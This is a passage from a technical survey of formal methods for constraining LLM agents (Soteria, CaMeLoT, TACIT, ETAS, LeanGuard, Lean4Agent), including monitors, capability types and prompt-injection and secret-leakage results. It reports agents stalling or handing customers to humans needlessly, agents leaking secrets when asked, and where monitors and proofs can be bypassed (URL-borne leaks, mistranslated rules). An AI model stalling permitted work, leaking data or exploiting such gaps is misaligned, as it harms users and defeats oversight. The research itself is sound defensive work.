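The plan looks reasonable, but it never checks whether the customer has flown.

To verify it, Soteria computes a symbolic state for each node, which is a formula that covers all the values the plan's variables could have there. Each step adds the guard and the postcondition of the tool it calls:

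| Node | What the verifier can assume |
|---|---|
| LOOKUP | `rid` is a valid reservation number |
| CHECK_AGE | also, `resv` satisfies the look-up tool's postcondition |
| CHECK_RULES | also, `hrs` satisfies the time tool's postcondition |
| DO_CANCEL | also, `hrs` is at most 24 |
| NOT_PERMITTED | as at CHECK_RULES, and `hrs` is more than 24 |

If several paths lead to the same node, the verifier joins their formulas with "or". It then passes three kinds of conditions to Dafny, the verifier from the section on SMT solvers.

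**Tool contracts.** The symbolic state and the guard must together imply the precondition of the tool about to run. At DO_CANCEL, for example, they must imply the precondition of `cancel`.

**Progress** requires that every node be reachable and that at least one way forward always be open. The guards in this plan cover every number of hours. If they were `hrs < 24` and `hrs > 24`, the plan would get stuck on a booking exactly 24 hours old, and Soteria would reject it.

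**Policy.** Soteria adds a log of each relevant call, with its position, arguments and result, to the proof for verification only. At each node where the plan can end, the log must satisfy every policy formula. At NOT_PERMITTED, the log contains no cancellation, so the formula about flown flights holds. At DONE, it contains a cancellation but no check for flown flights, so Dafny reports an error. Soteria reports the failed formula to the model, which revises the plan. In the main experiments, the model could retry up to eight times.

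A correct revision adds a node that calls `no_flown(rid)` and continues to CHECK_AGE only if the result is true. If the plan made the call but ignored the result, the log at DONE could contain a check that returned false, and the formula would still fail.

The log also records which tool results contributed to each variable, so Soteria can require a refund amount to come from the reservation record. This prevents the agent from making up a figure.

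### Reusable sub-plans

Most requests combine a few standard procedures, so Soteria keeps a library of sub-plans that it has already verified. The cancellation sub-plan guarantees that the reservation ends up cancelled, or unchanged if the policy forbids cancellation. For "cancel my reservation and refund me", the model writes a short plan that calls this sub-plan and another for refunds. The verifier checks the plan using only the sub-plans' contracts, without examining their steps again. Any rule that links the cancellation to the refund must therefore be provable from those contracts.

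In an airline test with GPT-5.4 mini, sub-plans reduced the median plan size from 11 nodes to 8. Soteria fully verified 65 of 68 plans with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them. The errors also became easier to fix. Most of the remaining failures with sub-plans were syntax errors, whereas without sub-plans the model often violated the policy on every attempt.

### Running the plan

A verified plan guarantees compliance only if the agent follows it. By default, Soteria shows the model the plan as a flowchart, removes branches as results arrive, and lets the model choose its tool calls. Before each call runs, a monitor checks it against the tool contracts and the policy by searching the trace, without using a solver. If the monitor blocks a call, the model can use the flowchart to look for another path.

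Soteria also has a strict mode, which requires a fully verified plan and permits only the calls in it. Suppose a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another. If the plan covers only the cancellation, strict mode blocks the harmless look-up, while the default mode allows it. In the default mode, Soteria can also proceed with a partly verified plan, warn the model about the formulas it couldn't prove, and rely on the monitor to enforce them.

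### Results on 207 tasks

The researchers tested Soteria with four models on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long procedures involving files, documents and other tools. They compared it with an unguarded agent and three runtime guardrails: a language-model judge called NeMo Guardrails, AgentSpec's hand-written rules, and Agent Behavioral Contracts, which checks conditions during the run. Soteria had no violations with any model. Its monitor enforces the same formulas that define a violation, so a later section examines this result more carefully.

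The table gives the share of tasks completed without a violation, first for the best of the other four methods and then for Soteria:

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

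The gains range from 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points. The largest, for Opus on retail tasks, came mostly from better guidance. Without a plan, Opus often collected all the necessary information and then handed the customer to a human. In one case, it made 11 look-ups for a simple exchange and stopped without completing it. On retail tasks that required a database change, Opus called the expected tool 57% of the time without a plan and 100% of the time with a plan that specified which change to make and when.

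Soteria's advantage on Toolathlon depends on how much the violations matter. If they are ignored, the unguarded Opus agent completed 30.2% of the tasks and Soteria 18.6%. With Haiku, the figures were 16.3% and 9.3%. Most violations there came from agents that wrote files without first looking at the folder or reading the result back. A file can be correct even if the agent skipped both steps, so some users would reasonably prefer the unguarded agent. An airline would care more about violations such as cancelling trips that passengers have partly flown.

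The main results come from one attempt per task. The researchers also ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4 mini, but to save money they allowed only three retries per plan. Soteria's success rate averaged 50.8%, against 48.0% for AgentSpec, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Soteria's lead over AgentSpec with this model in the main results may therefore depend on the extra retries, or partly on chance. The researchers corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results, so the specifications may work better on these tasks than on new tasks.

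### Which part did the work

To separate the effects, the researchers added Soteria's components one at a time on the airline tasks. Each cell gives the success rate and the total number of violations:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44%, 13 violations | 32%, 27 violations |
| + verification | 46%, 10 violations | 32%, 24 violations |
| + sub-plans | 50%, 12 violations | 38%, 22 violations |
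| + monitor | 60%, none | 62%, none |

Verification alone removed only three violations for each model. A model that can depart from the plan can break the policy however good the plan is, and preventing that required the monitor. The monitor also produced the largest increases in success, partly because a task with a violation doesn't count as a success.

The experiment didn't test the monitor without a plan, so it can't show how much plans add to a good monitor. AgentSpec is the closest comparison, with success rates of 50% and 36%, but it let some violations through. Yu and colleagues greatly reduced violations on airline tasks with a gate that checks calls one at a time, without a plan. Their agent also became more consistent. The rate at which it succeeded in all five runs of a task rose from 51% to 67% of its single-run success rate. For short procedures such as cancelling one reservation,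 a good monitor may provide most of the benefit.

Planning also adds cost and delay in conversations, because Soteria writes a new plan each time the customer replies. With GPT-5.4 mini, the average airline task cost 3.1 cents without guardrails and 12.5 cents with Soteria. With Opus, the cost rose from 32 cents to 80. Planning typically added between half a second and three seconds per reply, depending on the model, and occasionally about eight seconds. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and on these Soteria cost less than the unguarded agent with all four models. With Opus, the cost fell from 97 cents to 43, though some of that saving may come from tasks that the agent abandoned early.

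### Steps that must happen later

One Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. This is a liveness property, so a monitor that checks single calls can't enforce it. But a plan has a definite end, so the verifier can check whether every path from a write to the end includes the read. Soteria's monitor checks again when the agent finishes, in case it deviated from the plan.

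Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, apply the same idea to agents that respond to computer-security alerts. They build on CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system in which one language model writes a plan as restricted Python code. Another model, which has no access to tools, reads untrusted text. CaMeL checks each call as it runs. CaMeLoT first converts the plan into a finite graph and uses a model checker, a program that explores every path through the graph, to test rules such as

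$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{open ticket} \Rightarrow \mathbf{AF}(\text{resolve ticket} \vee \text{escalate ticket})).$$

$\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path", and $\mathbf{AF}$ means "eventually, on every path". The agent must therefore eventually resolve each ticket it opens or pass it to the response team.

Another rule requires the response team's approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. Suppose the user's request doesn't mention approval, so the plan omits it. With CaMeL alone, the agent might complete a long investigation before the last step fails. CaMeLoT finds the omission before the investigation starts and gives the model the path that breaks the rule, so the model can add a request for approval.

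Nikolaou and colleagues took a safe plan and wrote seven unsafe versions, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers deliberately chose rules that CaMeL isn't designed to express, so the test shows that CaMeLoT can check a wider range of rules, but it doesn't measure how often real plans contain such mistakes.

CaMeLoT can also check whether a plan does what the user asked, because a plan that does nothing satisfies every prohibition. A language model reads the request and selects requirements from a fixed list of forms, such as "this tool must eventually run". Ordinary code then turns those requirements into formulas. For 85 of 97 tasks, the model identified exactly the state-changing tools the task required. When four models wrote the formulas directly, each produced at least one that was invalid or referred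 to something that didn't exist.

### What a verifier can't know in advance

Nikolaou and colleagues could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies as checks on a plan. The other six depend on facts that are available only when the plan runs, such as who has permission to read a shared file at that moment, so CaMeL still has to check those policies during the run.

A verifier can also reject a safe plan because the verifier lacks information. Before a plan runs, CaMeLoT can't determine whether the description of a calendar event came from the user or a stranger, so it treats the text as untrusted and may block a plan that uses it. CaMeLoT also ignores the conditions on branches, so it may reject a plan because of a path that the agent could never take. Soteria keeps those conditions but doesn't allow plans that return to an earlier node.

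Soteria's proofs also assume that the tool contracts describe the tools accurately. Suppose the contract of `no_flown` guarantees that "true" means the customer has flown no part of the trip, but the real tool also returns "true" when the flight record is missing. Soteria will still verify the cancellation plan, and the agent may cancel a trip that the customer has partly flown. The monitor won't detect the error, because the call was made and returned "true".

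The monitor compares each tool's result with its postcondition and stops the run if they conflict, but by then the tool has already acted. It compares only the arguments and the result, so it would miss a cancellation tool that also silently cancelled a companion's reservation. CaMeLoT depends less on contracts because it treats tools as black boxes, recording which ones run and where their arguments come from. It therefore lacks the information that deleting `*.txt` removes more files than deleting `foo.txt`.

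## Restricting agent-written code with types

Soteria and CaMeLoT check plans in restricted formats. Many agents instead write ordinary programs, which can combine several tools, loop over the results and define new functions. *L3M* (2026), a paper on agents that extend themselves, points out that such code usually comes with no explicit statement of its authority.

A typed language can limit what agent-written code does. The agent submits its whole program, and a compiler checks it against the types of the available tools. The program runs only if it compiles. Otherwise, the agent receives the compiler's error messages and tries again.

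Type-checking a whole program before running it prevents some half-finished actions. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance as a number. The model's code subtracts the 50 but then returns text. In a language that finds type errors only at runtime, the balance would already have changed by the time the error was found. LACUNA, which uses Scala, rejects the program before the subtraction runs, so the balance stays at 100. But a program that compiles can still fail partway. If it books a new flight and the booking system then refuses to cancel the old one, the customer ends up with two tickets.

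The types in these systems are much less expressive than Lean's. They record which tools and resources a piece of code may use, but they can't state that a booking is at most 24 hours old. *$\lambda_A$* (2026), a small formal language for combining agents, also leaves dependent types to future work. With these simpler types, the model never has to write a proof, and nobody has to write a full specification for each task.

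### Capabilities in TACIT

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, a tool server that compiles and runs Scala programs written by an agent. TACIT treats the agent's main model as a possible attacker that may submit any code.

TACIT controls code through capabilities. A capability is an ordinary program value that lets code do something, such as read a folder or contact a website, and code without the value can't do it. Scala 3 has an experimental feature called capture checking, which records in a function's type which capabilities the function uses:

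| Type | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `String -> Unit` | takes text, returns nothing useful, and uses no capabilities |
| `String ->{f} Unit` | the same, but may use the capability `f` |
| `String => Unit` | the same, but may use any capability |

A function of the first kind is pure, meaning it has no side effects. It can't print, write a file or send a message, because each of those requires a capability.

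TACIT uses pure functions to protect secrets. When agent code reads a confidential file, it receives the text inside a wrapper called `Classified`. The main way to work on the text is the wrapper's `map` method:

```
def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

`T` is the type of the secret and `U` is the type of the result. The single arrow requires `op` to be pure, and the result comes back inside a new wrapper. Suppose an airline agent has to tidy up a customer's passport number without seeing it:

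```
requestFileSystem("/customers") {
  val passport = readClassified("/customers/passport.txt")
  passport.map(p => p.trim.toUpperCase)   // accepted
  passport.map(p => println(p))           // rejected
}
```

The accepted function removes spaces and converts letters to uppercase. It uses no capabilities, so its type is `String -> String`, which fits `map`. The rejected function prints the number, and in TACIT `println` needs a capability for output. If we call that capability `io`, the function's type is `String ->{io} Unit`, but `map` requires `String -> Unit`. The compiler reports that `io` can't flow into an empty set of capabilities. If the agent submits both lines together, neither runs.

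The same check limits how long file access lasts. `requestFileSystem` opens a folder for the block of code that follows it, and an agent might try to keep the access for later:

```
val later = requestFileSystem("/customers") {
  () => access("/customers/notes.txt").read()
}
```

The block returns a function that reads the file when called. The function's type must include the file-system capability, which exists only inside the block, so the type is invalid outside it and the compiler rejects the program. The block could return the text of `notes.txt` instead, because text isn't a capability.

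TACIT's types don't cover everything. Whether a path lies inside `/customers` depends on the path's value, so TACIT checks this at run time and raises an error if the path is outside.

### Working with secrets that the model can't see

An agent can process a confidential document without receiving its text. Odersky and colleagues describe a request to compare versions of confidential contracts. The main model writes a program that finds the differences, passes them to a separate trusted model for a summary, and saves the result. The text stays inside the wrapper throughout. If the program prints the summary, the user's terminal shows it, but the main model receives only `Classified(****)`.

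TACIT compiles agent code in a safe mode that forbids unchecked type casts and reflection (looking up parts of a program by name while it runs), because code that could pass off an impure function as pure would defeat the scheme. An exception could also leak a secret in its error message, so TACIT catches exceptions and turns them into ordinary values, which the wrapper can hold.

A sandbox can't easily provide this protection. The agent may legitimately read the contracts and contact its model provider, so a sandbox that permits both actions separately would let the agent send the contracts to the provider. TACIT's types restrict the flow of data between the two actions.

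Earlier work co-authored by Odersky includes machine-checked soundness proofs for the core of capture checking. Odersky and colleagues write that a further argument is needed to show that safe mode provides its intended guarantee. That guarantee also depends on the compiler, the roughly 1,000 lines of TACIT's reusable library, and the trusted model's server, which must not retain one document while answering a question about another.

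### Did secrets leak?

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a sample software project with a folder of secrets. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, making 120 trials, and added 11 trials in which the user asked for secrets directly or impersonated someone with authority. Each model went through all 131 trials twice, once with wrapped secrets and once with secrets as plain text. These are the shares of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output:

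| Model | Trials | Wrapped | Plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 with injections | 100% | 100% |
| | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 81.8% |
| | all 131 | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 with injections | 100% | 97.5% |
| | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 27.3% |
| | all 131 | 100% | 91.6% |

Sonnet resisted all 120 injections without the wrapper, so those trials provide little evidence about the types. The clearest evidence comes from the 11 malicious requests, where MiniMax leaked secrets in eight trials without the wrapper and in none with it.

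The wrapper didn't make the ordinary tasks harder. Sonnet completed 99.2% of them with wrapped secrets and 83.3% with plain text. With plain text, it more often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection. MiniMax completed 90.0% with wrapped secrets and 88.3% with plain text.

The researchers also adapted the four standard domains of AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, and ran 963 attack trials with each of two other models. One attack succeeded by the benchmark's criteria. In that trial, the agent booked the hotel the user wanted but also quoted reviews containing the attacker's recommendation of another hotel. The policy allowed the agent to show public reviews, so the types did not block them.

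Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's task success on AgentDojo as comparable to CaMeL's, but with o4-mini-high, TACIT completed fewer tasks in all four domains. In the office domain, it completed 52.9% against CaMeL's 81.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the results were mixed, and CaMeL failed almost all the travel tasks.

### The cost of writing typed code

To find out whether typed programs make agents less capable, Odersky and colleagues ran the airline and retail tasks of *τ²-Bench* ten times each. The table shows average success with ordinary tool calls and then with TACIT:

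| Model | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% → 45.2% | 53.3% → 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% → 61.0% | 75.1% → 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% → 58.6% | 74.6% → 75.5% |

The gains range from 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points, and the smaller ones could be chance. The researchers attribute the gains to the compiler's error messages and the structured results that typed tools return. In each of the six comparisons, at most 7.9% of the programs needed a retry. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, MiniMax's success rate fell from 43.3% to 41.7%, a difference of five bugs.

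These results don't measure obedience to the airline's policy. The cancellation tool has the type

```
def cancelReservation(reservationId: String): Reservation
```

so a program that cancels the 30-hour reservation compiles. The policy was still only text in the prompt.

LACUNA, from the same research group, had worse results on *τ²-Bench*. Across 392 tasks in four domains, deepseek-v4-flash solved 90.0% with ordinary tool calls and 76.0% with LACUNA. The paper calls this "on par", which is hard to accept given the 14-point gap. A weaker model, gemini-3.1-flash-lite, fell from 33.2% to 29.1%.

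LACUNA requires more of the model, because each request is a gap in a running program and the model has to fill it with code that compiles there, alongside the variables and results of earlier turns. The compiler rejected 22.4% of DeepSeek's programs on retail tasks and 89% of Gemini's on telecom tasks. Zhao and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning, which may have made the coding harder. They expect better prompts or further training to help.

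### What TACIT leaves open

Odersky and colleagues list three problems that they don't try to solve:

- **Wrong answers.** The types limit what a program can touch, so a program that cancels the wrong customer's reservation, or summarizes a contract incorrectly, can still compile.
- **Timing.** A pure function can take longer for some secrets than for others. Code outside the wrapper might learn something from the delay.
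- **External commands.** If the agent may start another program, Scala's types no longer apply inside it. TACIT then relies on a list of permitted commands, and the researchers recommend adding a sandbox.

### Typed tool-call messages

Metere's refinement type, introduced in the section on dependent types, applies to each tool-call message and leaves the agent free to write code in any language. It concerns skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for an agent. Each skill has a manifest $M$ that declares the kinds of action it may take. The function that carries out messages has the type

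$$\text{dispatch}_M : \{e{:}\text{Message} \mid \text{kind}(e)\in M\} \to \text{Result}.$$

If a skill declares only web searches, a message that requests a payment doesn't fit this type. Metere's theorem states that no undeclared kind of message can reach a real tool, whatever the model produces. The theorem assumes that the type checker is sound and the software contains no route around `dispatch`.

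The theorem doesn't cover what happens inside a script. A skill could send a permitted message that starts a script, and the script could then contact a website on its own. Metere therefore adds an analysis of the scripts, which in his worked example finds one that writes to a cache folder without declaring it. The guarantee for scripts assumes that the analysis misses nothing. The released software only searches the text of each script for patterns, which can miss an effect written in an unexpected way, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to the software.

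Metere also claims a limit on how much information a manipulated model can leak per message. With $n$ declared kinds of action, the limit is $\log_2(n+1)$ bits, or about 1.6 bits for two kinds. But the calculation ignores the message's arguments, so a permitted web request could carry a whole document in its URL. TACIT would block this if the document were inside a `Classified` wrapper.

Metere's tests are 53 unit tests, all passing, and a demonstration on a sample skill. They check that the software behaves as designed but don't measure how well an agent works with it.

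### Effects in order: ETAS

Neither TACIT nor Metere's type can require one action to come before another. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ETAS*, present a language whose types record both the actions a program may request and their order. Their main example requires human approval before an agent changes a code repository. The same pattern for a cancellation looks like this:

```
spec AskFirst = Customer.confirm >> Booking.cancel;

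flow cancelTrip(r: Reservation) → unit
    ![Customer.confirm, Booking.cancel] ~ AskFirst {
  if perform Customer.confirm(r) {
    perform Booking.cancel(r);
  }
}
```

The `spec` line requires the code to ask for confirmation before any cancellation. The list after `!` gives the effects that callers of `cancelTrip` must expect, and `~ AskFirst` attaches the rule.

Write $c$ for a confirmation request and $x$ for a cancellation. The program can produce the sequence $c$ (the customer refuses) or $cx$ (the customer agrees). The compiler checks every stage of these sequences against the rule:

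$$\{\text{nothing},\; c,\; cx\} \subseteq \{\text{sequences with no } x \text{ before the first } c\}.$$

This holds, so the compiler has proved that the program follows the rule. The compiler rejects a program that can only produce $xc$. If some paths produce $cx$ and others produce $xc$, it accepts the program but adds a runtime monitor that stops any cancellation without an earlier confirmation request.

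ETAS also checks dry runs. A developer can install a handler that intercepts `Booking.cancel` and does nothing, so tests don't cancel real trips. In many effect systems, the intercepted action disappears from the program's type. ETAS keeps a record of the request to cancel, so a program that skips the confirmation step fails the check during testing too.

But the rule concerns only the order of requests. If a programmer swaps the branches so that the trip is cancelled when the customer says no, the sequences are still $c$ and $cx$, and the program passes. The rule also allows one confirmation to cover ten cancellations, or a confirmation about one reservation to precede the cancellation of another. Agent-C's rules can connect the arguments of two calls. ETAS leaves these cases to the program's own conditions and to a final check by the software that carries out the action.

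Tan and colleagues prove on paper that every run obeys its order rules, either because the compiler has proved that it will or because the monitor enforces them. The proof assumes complete mediation, meaning every effect the agent can have passes through the checked interface. Their safety tests used scripted model replies. A coding agent's file-reading component behaved as expected in all ten scenarios: four finished normally and six ended in a correct refusal. The compiler also accepted two valid programs and rejected four faulty ones. A separate Python model of the monitors agreed with a direct reading of the rules in all 419,712 comparisons. These tests give some evidence that the implementation is correct, but they are too few and too simple to show how well ETAS would handle programs written by a live model.

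### Getting closer to the cancellation rule

Suppose an airline gives its agent the cancellation tool and, in ETAS, also adopts the `AskFirst` rule. The three designs would then treat these faulty programs differently:

| Fault | TACIT | Metere's messages | ETAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests a kind of action it was never given | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| Sends a protected file over a permitted connection | rejected | accepted | accepted |
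| Cancels without asking the customer | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| Cancels the 30-hour reservation after asking | accepted | accepted | accepted |

The airline could use TACIT's capabilities to catch the last fault. It would replace `cancelReservation` with a function such as

```
def ifCancellable[T](id: String)(op: CancelPermit^ => T): Option[T]
```

The `^` marks the permit as a tracked capability. The function would look up the reservation, check its age and flight record, and run the agent's block only if both checks passed. The block would receive a permit whose single method cancels that reservation. Agent code couldn't create a permit itself, and the compiler would stop it from keeping one for later, when the passenger might have boarded. But the checks inside `ifCancellable` would be ordinary code, so if a programmer typed 48 hours instead of 24, every program would still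 compile. The `cancel` function in Lean, by contrast, requires a proof that the reservation meets the limit stated in the function's type.

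## Proving actions and workflows correct in Lean

The `cancel` function from the section on dependent types enforces one rule on one tool. A full policy has dozens of rules, and some depend on earlier events, such as whether the agent has looked up a reservation. Researchers have used Lean to prove that a proposed action complies with the policy. They have also used it to prove that each step of a workflow gets what it needs from the steps before it, although a workflow that passes this check can still cancel the wrong reservation.

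### What LeanGuard proves in advance

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, present a runtime monitor whose policies are Lean programs. A policy contains permits, which make a kind of action available, requirements, which must hold, and forbids, which block an action outright. LeanGuard allows a call under these conditions:

$$\text{allow} \;\Leftrightarrow\; \text{some permit holds} \,\wedge\, \text{every requirement holds} \,\wedge\, \text{no forbid holds} \,\wedge\, \text{no rule hits an error}.$$

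The last condition covers missing data. If a reservation has no flight record, LeanGuard denies the cancellation, because a rule that checks for flown flights can't count as satisfied just because it finds none.

Rules about the past use three operators. "Previous" refers to the last relevant event, "once" means something happened earlier, and "since" means a condition has held ever since some event. A rule can restrict each operator to a time window or to events about one reservation.

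Sankar and colleagues define separately, in a Lean library for temporal logic, what each operator is supposed to mean. They then prove that the program that evaluates the rules agrees with that definition on every possible history. A much simplified version for "once" looks like this:

```
def once {Event : Type} (p : Event → Bool) : List Event → Bool
  | []     => false
  | e :: h => p e || once p h

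theorem once_correct {Event : Type} (p : Event → Bool)
    (h : List Event) :
    once p h = true ↔ ∃ e ∈ h, p e = true := by
  induction h with
  | nil => simp [once]
  | cons e h ih => simp [once, ih]
```

The first part is the program that runs. It searches the history from newest to oldest for an event that satisfies `p`. The theorem states that the program returns true exactly when such an event exists. The proof is by induction, so it covers histories of every length.

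Lean can prove by induction that a property holds for histories of any length. In contrast, Agent-C's SMT solver checks one trace at a time, and a solver that unrolls the evaluator covers only histories up to a fixed length. Dafny could also prove the small theorem above without dependent types, because it can turn an induction into solver queries.

Unlike Agent-C, LeanGuard can't detect dead ends, because its operators concern only the past. Under the three refund rules from "Checking each tool call before it runs", it would allow the cancellation.

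### What happens on each call

Lean checks all of LeanGuard's proofs when the developers build the policy, and a script rejects any theorem that relies on `sorry` or a nonstandard axiom. When the agent proposes a call, LeanGuard only runs the compiled program.

If the agent tries to cancel the 30-hour reservation, LeanGuard reads the booking time from the database, finds that the cancellation requirement fails, and denies the call. It can also return the name of the failed rule and a plain-language hint. If LeanGuard allows a call, it records the call before running the tool, so an agent that loses its connection halfway through a refund can't issue it twice.

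The theorem guarantees that LeanGuard allows only calls that satisfy the Lean policy. This protects the airline only if the database facts are accurate and every call with consequences passes through LeanGuard.

A language model drafted the Lean policies from the benchmark's text, and the researchers corrected them by hand. The final policies contain 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines of Lean.

LeanGuard's design calls for a trusted screen on which the customer confirms an action. Each confirmation is valid once, and only for the exact call and database state the customer saw. In the experiments with simulated customers, a language model stood in for this screen by reading the conversation and deciding what the customer had approved. The model made mistakes, including recording an approval without the customer's payment limit. The proof therefore shows that a matching, unused confirmation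 is on record, but not that the customer agreed.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) instead requires a proof for every call. The designer specifies what must remain true of the system's state and models how each tool might change that state. The agent must prove that its chosen call preserves the condition, or the call doesn't run. Since checking a proof is easier than finding one, this design can enforce conditions that no program can decide in general. For a rule as simple as the cancellation rule, a proof for every call would add work but little assurance.

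### LeanGuard's results

Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks from *τ²-Bench*. They compared LeanGuard with ToolSafe, in which a trained model judges each call, and Progent, which restricts calls with symbolic rules. The table combines all five models:

| Guard | Runs in which a forbidden call took effect (of 1,390) | Tasks completed |
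|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 72.7% |
| ToolSafe | 22 | 71.6% |
| Progent | 36 | 66.9% |
| LeanGuard, denial only | 0 | 68.9% |
| LeanGuard, denial with reasons | 0 | 70.9% |

LeanGuard scores zero by construction, because its own rules define which calls are forbidden. ToolSafe and Progent did not enforce those rules, and neither one's result differed significantly from the result with no guard. The first three counts are also too low, because the researchers couldn't check afterwards whether customers had consented.

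Across both versions, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls, including 338 attempts to change data without the customer's confirmation. Another 534 were calls to tools the agent had no permit to use, mostly tools on the customer's phone.

Success on retail tasks dropped from 73.9% to 66.0%, even when the agent received reasons. One rule, stricter than the benchmark's policy, allowed only one modification per order and stopped 158 calls, which may explain part of the drop. Airline success rose from 68.8% to 71.2%, a difference of six runs out of 250.

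As a separate measure, a language model read the transcripts and found violations in 9.7% of runs without a guard and 6.5% of runs with LeanGuard and reasons. In the guarded runs it objected to 97 calls, and 38 of those objections concerned consent that LeanGuard had on record. Some of the 38 probably came from mistakes by the language model and others from mistakes by the simulated confirmation screen.

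On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct prompt injections from 57.9% to 5.9%, and that of injections hidden in tool results from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the policy let agents read data but not change it. The telecom tasks are fairer evidence because few of them require changes. In that domain, the success rate on ordinary tasks stayed at 75%, while that of direct injections fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

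LeanGuard did not allow a call that changed data in any of the 289 attacks that still succeeded. The harm was in the agent's reply, such as a wrong bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis.

Sankar and colleagues don't report how long an ordinary check takes, but they do time an experimental repair tool. The tool edits a denied call until Lean can prove that the policy allows it, for instance by redirecting a refund to the original payment method. It repaired 88 of the 252 denials that changing the call's arguments might have fixed. The search took a median of 2 milliseconds, and checking the resulting proof took 8. The researchers ran the tool on recorded conversations, so the agents never received the repairs.

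### The Lean-Agent Protocol

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a similar gateway for financial agents, called the Lean-Agent Protocol. Compliance officers write rules in English, such as "Do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital." Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, translates them into Lean. When an agent proposes a trade, the gateway turns the claim that the trade complies into a mathematical statement and allows the trade only if Lean proves that statement.

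The paper claims "cryptographic-level compliance certainty at microsecond latency" but reports no experiments. Its roadmap starts with a trial that would compare the system's decisions with those of human reviewers and measure how often Aristotle mistranslates a rule. Until someone runs that trial, the design remains a proposal with an unknown error rate.

The 5-microsecond latency figure comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, whose developers use Lean to verify its authorization engine. Those tests timed a Lean program that evaluates access requests, not the construction and checking of a new proof for each action. The 8 milliseconds in LeanGuard's repair experiment is a closer comparison and is 1,600 times as long. The gateway also has to find each proof before the kernel can check it, and a failure to find one doesn't show that the trade breaks a rule.

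Rashie identifies the translation from English as the main vulnerability. If an attacker gets Aristotle to map a restricted action to a permitted symbol, Lean will correctly prove the wrong statement. An accidental mistranslation has the same effect. For example, if Aristotle applies the 10% limit to each trade separately, an agent can make ten trades of 9% each. The paper relies on a sandbox to contain a successful attack, but a wrongly approved trade would leave the sandbox through the permitted interface.

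Dependent types add little to the decision for a limit like this, because comparing a trade with a limit is linear arithmetic, which an SMT solver handles well. Lean's advantage would be a stored proof that an auditor could recheck with a small kernel.

### Lean4Agent's three layers

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean for the second purpose, checking that a workflow's steps fit together. A workflow here is a graph of English instructions. Each step tells a language model what to do and names the information it reads and writes.

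The first layer checks the graph's structure: whether the agent can reach every step, and whether an earlier step produces each variable that a later one reads. In one faulty workflow, four searches run in parallel, but no step collects their results, so the step that should merge them has nothing to read.

In the second layer, which checks meaning, a language model reads each instruction and writes preconditions and postconditions for the step, and Lean checks whether earlier steps establish each precondition. In one example, a step produces a list of quotations named `snippets`, but the next step expects `passages` and `summary`. This layer also includes design rules for whole workflows, such as requiring an agent that answers multiple-choice questions to judge the options independently.

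The third layer examines the trace after a run to find the step that failed. Lean and Python code check whatever they can, and a language model judges the rest.

### The LLMExec assumption

The second layer runs before the model has done anything, so it has to assume something about the model. Wang and colleagues call this assumption LLMExec. For every step $i$ and every situation $\Pi$,

$$\Pi \models \text{pre}_i \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, \Pi' = \text{LLM}(i,\Pi):\; \Pi' \models \text{post}_i.$$

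In words, if a step's precondition holds, the model can produce a result that meets the postcondition. Consider a workflow with three steps for the airline:

| Step | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up | there is a reservation number | there is a record with the booking time and flight history |
| 2. Decide | there is such a record | there is a verdict that follows the cancellation rule |
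| 3. Act | there is a verdict | the agent has cancelled if the verdict allows it, and otherwise refused |

With $P$ for preconditions and $Q$ for postconditions, the argument is

$$P_1 \xrightarrow{\text{assumed}} Q_1 \xrightarrow{\text{proved}} P_2 \xrightarrow{\text{assumed}} Q_2 \xrightarrow{\text{proved}} P_3 \xrightarrow{\text{assumed}} Q_3.$$

Lean proves that a record from step 1 is what step 2 needs and that a verdict from step 2 is what step 3 needs, but the proof assumes that the verdict follows the 24-hour rule. If the model miscalculates and allows the 30-hour cancellation, the workflow is still verified, and step 3 cancels the reservation.

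The proof also assumes only that a good result exists, so it shows only that the workflow can succeed. A safety guarantee has to cover every result the model might produce. Replacing "there exists" with "for all" would strengthen the conclusion, but it would assume that the model makes no mistakes on any step.

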